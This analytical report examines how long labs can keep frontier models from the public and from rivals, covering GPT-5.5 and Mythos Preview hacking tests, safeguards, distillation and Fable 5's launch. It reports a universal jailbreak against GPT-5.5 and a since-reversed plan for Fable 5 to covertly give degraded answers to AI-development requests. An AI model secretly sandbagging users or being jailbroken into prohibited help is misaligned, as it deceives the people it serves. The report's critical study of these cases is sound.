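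The partners were supposed to find and fix their own flaws before attackers had a comparable model. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release one. By 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and published the safeguards for selling it to outside developers (OpenAI, 2026). On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

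OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response, because 17 days is far too short for a large training run. Anthropic's forecast was off by a factor of at least ten, probably because it couldn't see OpenAI's unreleased models.

### How close GPT-5.5 came

One of the institute's two kinds of test was a set of 95 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a small, self-contained target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The tasks have four levels of difficulty and cover skills such as unpacking disguised malware and attacking encryption. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% at the hardest level and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4.

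The 2.8-point gap between the two leaders means very little. The published percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 expert tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72. Before the launch, the AI Security Institute had measured GPT-5.5 at 66.7% on such tasks, with a margin of error of 15.9 points either way, according to OpenAI's documentation for the model. Mythos Preview's score had also changed from the 73% reported earlier in April in the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

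The other test was a cyber range, a simulated company network with around 20 machines. The model started without passwords and had to steal some, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. This took 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten. Both completed about 22 steps on average.

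Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 3% to 56% for two. GPT-5.5's count also changed between reports, from one success before launch to two on 30 April and three in May.

By then Mythos Preview had improved as well. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished the company network in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, built around an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The gap between its six successes on the company network and GPT-5.5's three could still be luck, but GPT-5.5 had failed every attempt at the industrial range, so Anthropic's model was probably somewhat ahead in May. A withheld model can keep improving while rivals catch up with the version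 the lab announced.

Neither range had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether either model would succeed against a well-defended network. This makes the scores a weaker measure of danger, but it matters less for comparing the two models, since both had the same easy conditions.

GPT-5.5 was also a fair replacement for Mythos Preview in work other than hacking. R&D World compared the companies' published scores and found the two models effectively tied on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro was clearly ahead on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web. GPT-5.5 Pro and Mythos Preview are also within a point of each other on Epoch AI's index.

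### Equal capability is not equal access

The public couldn't use the version of GPT-5.5 that did best in these tests. OpenAI had given the institute two versions, the one it was about to launch and one that refused fewer hacking requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute cautioned that its results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get.

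The public version had several layers of protection. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests for things like malware or stolen passwords. A fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) sent every conversation about cybersecurity to a slower model, which blocked answers it classified as too risky. For most users, the slower model also blocked large-scale searches for new flaws and attacks that chain several flaws together. OpenAI could review accounts that repeatedly triggered the system, then restrict or ban them.

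These layers also stop some honest people. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what happens when somebody asks for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers to write a scanner that checks for the flaw. The version for security staff whom OpenAI has vetted writes the attack and tests it on a dummy server. So a security tester whom neither company had vetted could get an equally capable model on 24 April and still be unable to use it for this task.

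Skilled attackers may have had less trouble. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got prohibited answers to every malicious query OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. OpenAI says the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and verified. A criminal who found such a jailbreak would also have had to avoid a ban long enough to use it.

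The wait therefore varied a good deal between users. The table is based on the assumption that Anthropic would otherwise have started selling Mythos Preview on 7 April, and it covers only models that companies offer through their own services.

| User | First comparable supply | Wait from 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing partner | Mythos Preview | none |
| Firm that wants a better general model | GPT-5.5 | 17 days |
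| Security team that OpenAI vets | GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks | 17 days, plus the vetting |
| Security team that neither company vets | none by the end of June | over 12 weeks |
| Attacker who can defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards | GPT-5.5 | 17 days, plus the time to defeat them |
| Attacker who cannot | none by the end of June | over 12 weeks |

GPT-5.5 was an almost complete replacement for Mythos Preview for firms that wanted a better general model. It was only a partial replacement for hacking, the ability that led Mythos Preview's developer to hold it back. How much of that ability users could get from GPT-5.5 depends on safeguards that nobody outside OpenAI had fully tested.

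### What defenders did with the head start

In its 22 May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

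Repairs were much slower in open-source software, where the maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic had been scanning more than 1,000 such projects for several months with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of them by hand. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked for fewer reports because they couldn't keep up.

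The head start was 17 days, if it is measured to the date a comparable model went on general sale. That is long enough for a company like Mozilla to fix a lot of its own code, but much too short for open-source maintainers to work through hundreds of reports. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and users then have to install the patch. The software industry's convention gives maintainers 90 days before anyone publishes the details of a flaw. Any protection open-source maintainers had after 24 April came from GPT-5.5's safeguards, or from attackers being slow to use the model.

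### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the project would expand to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, to the company's knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, 63 days after 7 April, Anthropic began selling a public version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly this followed the company's statement about safeguards.

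The two announcements are consistent. On 2 June Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. When it launched the public model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, it said that it had put a fast release ahead of precision and that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests. If a classifier detects a question about hacking, or most questions about biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, reports that the same happens with attempts at distillation and some work on developing AI models. In Anthropic's early data, the switch to Opus 4.8 happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

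For the other 95%, the public now had a model about as good as Mythos Preview, or somewhat better, at less than half the price. The public did not get the hacking ability. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, though the tests included no attempt to get round the classifiers. Only the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. This split remained in November, when Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offered the latest version to vetted organisations and directed everyone else to Fable. Anthropic therefore withheld this level of general ability from the public for nine weeks, and has so far withheld the hacking ability for eight months.

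Safety may not explain all nine weeks. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may have been short of computing power, which fits its chip shortage that spring and its lease of Colossus 1 a month before the launch. Even at launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and restore it later if capacity allowed. The White House had also urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Axios. Outsiders can't work out how much each factor contributed, but if Anthropic couldn't have served the public before mid-May, for example, caution accounts for about four weeks of the delay and the chip shortage for the rest.

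Fable 5 became unavailable again on 12 June, after the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers had the models back the next day.

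Those 19 days come close to an experiment in what happens when a finished model becomes unavailable. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, and its Pro version was about level with Fable 5. A customer who needed a model of that quality could switch as soon as they had opened an account and adjusted some software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) made a similar point about hacking. Anthropic believed that the order rested on a jailbreak that let Fable 5 find some minor software flaws, and it said that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so it had a motive to stress how replaceable its model was.

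### Two delays from 2022

Labs had held back finished models before, and two cases from 2022 ended very differently.

Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021. For the next year and a half, it tested the model internally and let small groups of the public try it only in limited demonstrations. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, and said in March 2023 that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of deploying it. Neither company could stop another lab from releasing a chatbot, and OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November 2022, using a model from a series that had finished training early that year.

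In December 2022, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose, CNBC reported. But Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to users in the US and Britain on 21 March. Anthropic began offering Claude to businesses on 14 March. It said it did so because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which implies that users would no longer miss much if Claude were withheld.

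If Claude was ready by the end of May 2022, Anthropic's restraint kept a good chatbot from the public for at most about six months, until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic would have needed some of that time to build a service. The estimate assumes that ChatGPT was as good as the Claude of 2022, which nobody outside the labs could test.

By contrast, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on 14 March 2023. The company later said it had spent more than six of those months making the model safer and better behaved. Microsoft had put an early version into its Bing search engine in February, so some people used the model before its release without knowing it.

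OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training the model, and no other lab released an equal one in that time. Claude 3 Opus, the first model from another lab to match GPT-4, came out about 19 months after training ended, so OpenAI could have withheld GPT-4 for another year before users could get an equal model elsewhere. It is harder to say how much of the seven months counts as restraint. Part of the work done in that time made GPT-4 more useful as well as safer, and OpenAI would have had to do some of it before selling the model.

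### One release is enough

How long users wait depends on how many labs have a comparable model. If several do, the wait ends when the first of them releases its model, even if the others hold theirs back. If only one lab has such a model, that lab alone decides how long users wait, until a rival finishes training its own.

A small calculation shows how quickly numbers wear restraint down. Suppose that every lab with a finished model is equally cautious, with a 10% chance of releasing it in any given month, and that they decide independently. With *n* such labs, the average wait until the first release is

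*average wait in months = 1 / (1 − 0.9ⁿ)*

With one lab, the average wait is ten months. With three labs that are each just as careful, it falls to less than four months, and with five, to about two and a half. Real labs watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. But to keep the average wait at ten months, each of the five labs would have to be about five times less likely to release in a given month than a lab on its own.

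An attacker with a choice of equally capable models will pick the one with the weakest safeguards, so stronger safeguards on the others don't help against that attacker. Mythos Preview's partners therefore depended on other labs' safeguards, which Anthropic couldn't control. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without cyber safeguards, Anthropic's restriction would have kept the hacking ability from attackers for only 17 days.

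A lab can also release a model it had been withholding when a rival's release makes withholding it pointless. Anthropic did this with Claude in 2023. It's less clear that GPT-5.5 had this effect on Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to release models of that level once it had the necessary safeguards.

### What a rival still has to build

To turn a finished model into a product, a lab has to add safeguards, find enough chips to serve the model, and have customers who can buy it. How long that takes depends mostly on whether the lab already runs a similar service.

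For its GPT-5.5 safeguards, OpenAI extended monitors it had developed over its three previous releases to cover the new model's skill at long searches for flaws. Anthropic had more work to do, because it decided to block whole subjects on Fable 5 and spent weeks having outsiders attack the safeguards. A bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, although the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Both companies could do much of this work before they had a final model.

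A shortage of serving capacity can delay a lab for longer. A lab that has committed its chips to existing customers must take some away from them or find more, and it may have to ration the new model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Finding customers is the easiest part for an established lab, because its existing ones need only select the new model. A firm changing supplier has to approve the contract and how the new supplier will handle its data. Anthropic, for instance, insists on storing all customer traffic from Fable 5 for 30 days to look for misuse, which some firms can't accept.

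None of this shortens the wait if the rival is still training. If Anthropic had never trained Mythos Preview and OpenAI had kept to the same timetable, customers would have got GPT-5.5 on the same day. When a rival has to react, the wait depends on whether it already has a finished model on its own servers. If it does, it can decide to sell the model and do so within weeks or a few months. If it doesn't, it first needs the chips, the experiments and the training run, and then has to do all the work described here.

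When ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had already trained Claude but had no public service for it. It started selling Claude 104 days later. After GPT-4 came out, Anthropic took almost a year to offer an equal model.

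## Does keeping a model from rivals slow their own research?

If a lab sells access to its model, rivals can distil the model's outputs into their own models and use it to write training code, run experiments and check results. A lab that keeps its model to itself denies rivals both uses, but the labs closest to the frontier lose least because their own models can do much the same.

### What training on another model's outputs transfers

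Distillation starts with a large set of questions. The stronger model, or teacher, answers them, and the lab trains a weaker model, the student, to give the same answers. If the teacher writes out its working, the student learns to imitate the working too. The lab never needs the teacher's weights, training data or code. (The word once had a narrower technical meaning, and Epoch AI calls the present usage inaccurate, but it has stuck.)

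The best public example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their scores on three benchmarks: AIME, a hard mathematics contest for school students; MATH, a set of mostly easier contest problems; and GPQA, a set of science questions. Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token.

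| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within three points of R1 on MATH and within ten on GPQA. The smallest kept 86% of R1's MATH score but only about a third of its AIME score. On GPQA, a four-choice test, it scored 33.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. So even tiny models seem to learn methodical working on familiar kinds of problem, but not knowledge or harder reasoning. R1 has 671 billion parameters, including those idle at any moment, so it can store far more facts than any of the students.

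How much computing power distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that a model trained without a teacher would need several times as much pretraining to match the distilled models on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. These estimates are so far apart that either could mislead. Broader evidence points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models it distils them from, and in head-to-head votes people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models are worse at recalling facts, and distilled models may generally do better on popular tests than on other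 tasks.

This patchy evidence is the basis for Epoch AI's weakly held guess of a several-fold saving.

A lab that distils still has to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. Epoch AI credits Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, with the point that a model typically needs this training at large scale to reason well across many kinds of task. The lab needs practice tasks, a way to grade the model's attempts and the chips to run the training. It also needs a decent base model. Distilling R1 takes about four billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion.

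### The accusations of February 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. The last column assumes the same length for the other two labs, which is crude but gives a sense of scale.

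| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believes the lab was after | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming by agents, use of software tools | 100 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, programming, data analysis, computer use, vision | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies | 1 billion |

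Lambert and Epoch AI both think that 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, which on this estimate is less than the four billion tokens needed to distil R1. Its share might still have been useful, because DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a lab can use such grades in its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that labs also use Claude to write practice tasks for the same purpose. Access to another lab's model can thus make reinforcement learning easier, though a lab still has to do the training itself.

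MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is right, followers start benefiting from a release almost at once, so each day the lab withholds a model delays them by a day, unless another model is just as useful.

The accusations are broadly credible. Anthropic matched account data to the labs, and in two cases to particular staff, and says that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. But Anthropic went further and argued that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Its figures are counts of exchanges, which can't establish that, because nobody outside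 the three labs knows how much the exchanges improved their models. Anthropic also sells competing models and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, which the argument supports. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the company's claims contain too few facts to be fully believable.

### What losing the teacher would cost

Epoch AI's guess about savings gives a rough estimate of the delay. If distillation lets a follower reach some level of capability with 1/*k* of the computing power it would otherwise need, then without a model to distill from it has to wait an extra ln *k* / ln *g* years, just like a lab with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power. Here *g* is again the factor by which training costs fall each year. For a threefold saving, the wait is a year if costs fall threefold annually and about five months if they fall 16-fold. Some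 of that 16-fold fall probably comes from distillation itself, so five months may be too low.

That is what a follower loses if every good teacher model becomes unavailable at once, which one lab can't bring about alone. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 within 17 days, so a follower that could learn as much from either model lost at most 17 days. If only the newest models are unavailable, a follower can keep training on the outputs of older ones, and it loses only the difference between a very good teacher and a slightly better one.

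Withholding outputs also mostly affects diffusion. Imitation brings a student model towards its teacher's level, so a lab whose models are already at that level has little to copy. Withholding outputs could still delay the frontier indirectly, since a follower that uses less computing power to catch up has more left for trying to overtake the leaders. But a follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing power is unlikely to overtake them, whether or not it can copy their outputs.

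### Fable 5's hidden limits

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to sell a model to the public while making it less useful to rivals. It disclosed the plan on page 13 of the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5, where it reports its safety tests. If Fable 5 detected a request aimed at frontier model development, such as work on pretraining pipelines or AI chip design, it would deliberately give a weaker answer without the user knowing. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would do this by changing the request, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting a small part of its weights. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

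The figure is tiny because very few people build frontier models. It doesn't measure how much the limits would have slowed those who do.

Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company enforced the ban within the model because it worried about speeding up developers whose systems pose similar risks, perhaps without similar safeguards. The company said it was unsure how severe this risk was.

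The protest began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from people who rarely agree. Lambert called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" lent support to those who see AI safety as a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hinder medical research involving AI. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains that academics wouldn't be able to tell whether a poor test result reflected the model's ability or the hidden limits.

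Late on 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8, as questions about hacking do, and the user sees a notice. Companies that connect to the model through their own software get a refusal with a reason unless they have arranged a fallback. Anthropic said it had hidden the limits for speed, in an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and catch fewer innocent requests.

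In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for Anthropic to stop others from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, whether its reasons are safety or competition, but thinks the secrecy was a mistake.

The change mattered a lot to rivals, because a researcher who knows that a model has refused a job can give it to another model. With the hidden version, they might have spent days on bad advice, or dropped a good idea because Fable 5 had tested it badly. The hidden limits could have delayed rivals more than not selling them the model would have. Neither version had much time to slow anyone down, because the government order of 12 June soon took Fable 5 off the market until July.

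### Switching to another lab's model

Limits like these affect rivals in very different ways. OpenAI and Google have their own frontier models and don't need Claude to write their training code. A smaller American or European lab can use GPT-5.5, whose Pro version was about level with Fable 5. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than other frontier models, but she was talking about individual tests. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in July, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times* for the date.

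Chinese labs have fewer options. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Shen that they might find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own development. Chan was talking about only one company's model, though, and Anthropic's February post suggests that Chinese labs had been using models from several companies. If every American lab had limits as strict as Fable 5's, Chinese labs would have to rely on the best Chinese models, including open-weight ones such as Kimi-K3, which was about five months behind when it came out in July.

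Some of the data in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that a tool five months older would be much worse. On the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude did the grading. Anthropic also has each new model speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

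The models' judgement improved more slowly. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, proposed a better step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better than the researcher's choice only about a fifth of the time. A lab with the older model would lose a lot in carrying out experiments, but less in deciding which to run.

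Losing a model that greatly raises researchers' output need not slow a lab's progress in proportion. Anthropic's research staff estimated in March that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Thomas Kwa of METR argued separately that researchers' output had more than doubled, though some of his METR colleagues disagree. Kwa (2026) starts from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's staff were merging each day, and assumes that the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast. Code still needs review, which Anthropic says has become a bottleneck, and experiments still need chips.

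### What the lab does with the model itself

A lab's staff can use a model while the lab withholds it from the public. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for 105 days before Fable 5 went on sale. When Fable 5 came out, Lambert noted that a smarter successor was presumably well under way. Withholding a model might even help a lab's research for a while, because the lab can use chips that would otherwise serve customers, but it also gives up revenue that would pay for more chips.

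Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1% in February, according to company figures reported in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It took part as a collaborator or more in over 90% of that work. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

Epoch AI's scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. No part of the work had reached AL5. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, which it sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried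 out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic was relying on Claude to judge how much Claude does. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be noise, but the share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure its share of progress, and the tasks that people still lead may matter most.

METR looked for an effect on the models themselves. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80%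 of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

In its June system card, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), however, METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

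METR's estimates give some idea of how much sole use of a model could widen a lead. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI it would be moving at about 1.2. AI is making it roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Now let a lab have a tool that makes it *a* times as fast as rivals without it, and let it keep that tool to itself for a time *T*:

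*lead gained* = *T* × (*a* − 1)

If *a* is 1.6 and *T* is 105 days, the lab gains about two months, assuming rivals have no AI help at all. But rivals always have some model, so the gain depends on how much better the withheld one is. If it makes research 10% faster than the best alternative does, 105 days of sole use gains the lab ten or eleven days.

For the leading labs, the smaller figure is probably closer to the truth. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.5 for much of those 105 days, and their tools can't have been far behind. Labs that rely on other companies' products are worse off, because they face the full delay and face it again with each new model. Over several generations, losing about ten days each time could add up to a serious handicap, particularly if AI's share of research keeps growing.

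### Howard's reverse proposal

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, responded to the Fable 5 limits by proposing the reverse. He said the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote in the thread that Willison quotes. Howard would rather open AI up than slow it down, but he argued that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should start by restricting itself.

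Anthropic's limits tend to widen the leader's lead, because the leader keeps its best research tool while its followers get an older one. Howard's proposed rule would shrink that lead, easing the imbalance he complains of.

The frontier would still advance, however it is defined. Under Howard's rule, the leader loses one tool but keeps its researchers, chips and older models. By METR's figures, a lab that gave up all AI assistance would continue at about 1.2 times its old pace, or 62% of its present one. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because AI was already helping a little before October 2025. A leader that gave up only its newest model would slow down much less.

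Meanwhile, the followers would be using the best model, and the rule doesn't stop them from overtaking the lab that made it. Suppose the nearest rival is three months behind and moves at the leader's former speed, while the leader slows to 62% of that speed. The rival catches up after about eight months, and by then the frontier is three months behind where it would have been. If access to the leader's model makes the rival 10% faster, it catches up after a little over six months, and the delay is about two and a half months. Once the rival has the top-ranked model, it must stop using it for frontier research, while the former leader may start. The two labs could keep trading the lead, and the frontier would advance each time.

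When rivals are close behind the leader, the rule might hardly slow the frontier, because a follower that gets a better model gains about as much speed as the leader loses by going back to its second-best one. If several followers are within a few months of the leader, their combined gain could outweigh the leader's loss.

The rule would also be hard to apply. Which lab has the top-ranked model depends on the test, and someone would have to separate frontier research from everything else a lab does with its model. Anthropic had trouble with a similar distinction when it measured how much of its research computing went to safety. It arrived at about 6% for a sample week in July, but it had counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. If the leading lab could keep using its best model for safety research, it would have a lot of room to decide what counts as safety.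 Outsiders would struggle to check, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic kept from publication.

The frontier would stop advancing only if every lab near it gave up frontier research, including research done with older models. It would slow if all of those labs gave up just their strongest research tools and none let the others use its best model instead.

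## How long does an unpublished method stay out of rivals' hands?

A rival that can't use a lab's model may still copy the methods used to build it. To prevent that, the lab has to keep its methods secret, which it can do at three levels. It can hide that a result is possible, so that rivals have no particular reason to try for it. It can announce the result but hide the idea behind it. Or it can explain the idea but hide the details others need to reproduce it, such as the training code, data preparation and hyperparameters (settings engineers choose before training starts, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the weights).

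In May 2020, OpenAI announced that GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times larger than its predecessor, could do many tasks it had no special training for. The idea behind this result was that a model's errors shrink predictably as it gets more computing power, data and weights. OpenAI had published these "scaling laws" four months earlier. It also published GPT-3's hyperparameters, but it kept the training code and the weights private.

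Hiding the result probably protects a method best, but it works only while the lab keeps the product off the market. Some labs may be willing to hold products back. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release.

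### How methods get out

A paper can reveal the result, the idea and the details together, while a product reveals the result as soon as it goes on sale, and often part of the idea. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, anyone could see that it spent time reasoning before it answered. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* that AI developers were finding it easier to catch up with OpenAI in reasoning than in ordinary language models. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, but some of its researchers believed that rivals were using o1 to produce training data anyway, according to a passage of the article quoted in Gruber (2024).

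People also take methods with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may stop employees from disclosing particular information, but not from using their expertise and general insights. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*, xAI has sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching its staff, so it evidently thinks they take something valuable with them. Employees who stay also talk. The researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Rivals mostly learn from boasting that something works, but they may be able to rebuild it if they hire an engineer who knows the method.

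Rivals sometimes come up with an unpublished method themselves. An early example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recounts in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that people came up with it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. The method didn't spread widely at the time because few people had access to the model and it didn't yet work very well. So independent discovery doesn't guarantee that anyone makes much use of a method.

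The remaining way for a rival to get a method is to steal it. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, warned that American labs are vulnerable to hackers and insiders, through whom Chinese companies could obtain algorithmic secrets and training data. Toner also called Chinese AI scientists innovative and said it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that their progress rests solely on theft. It is hard to judge how much theft has happened, because successful thieves keep it secret. A method should be easier to steal than a model, because its essentials may fit on a few pages of notes, while the weights of a large model fill many disks. Yet *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the security of algorithmic secrets is likely more neglected than that of weights.

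### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

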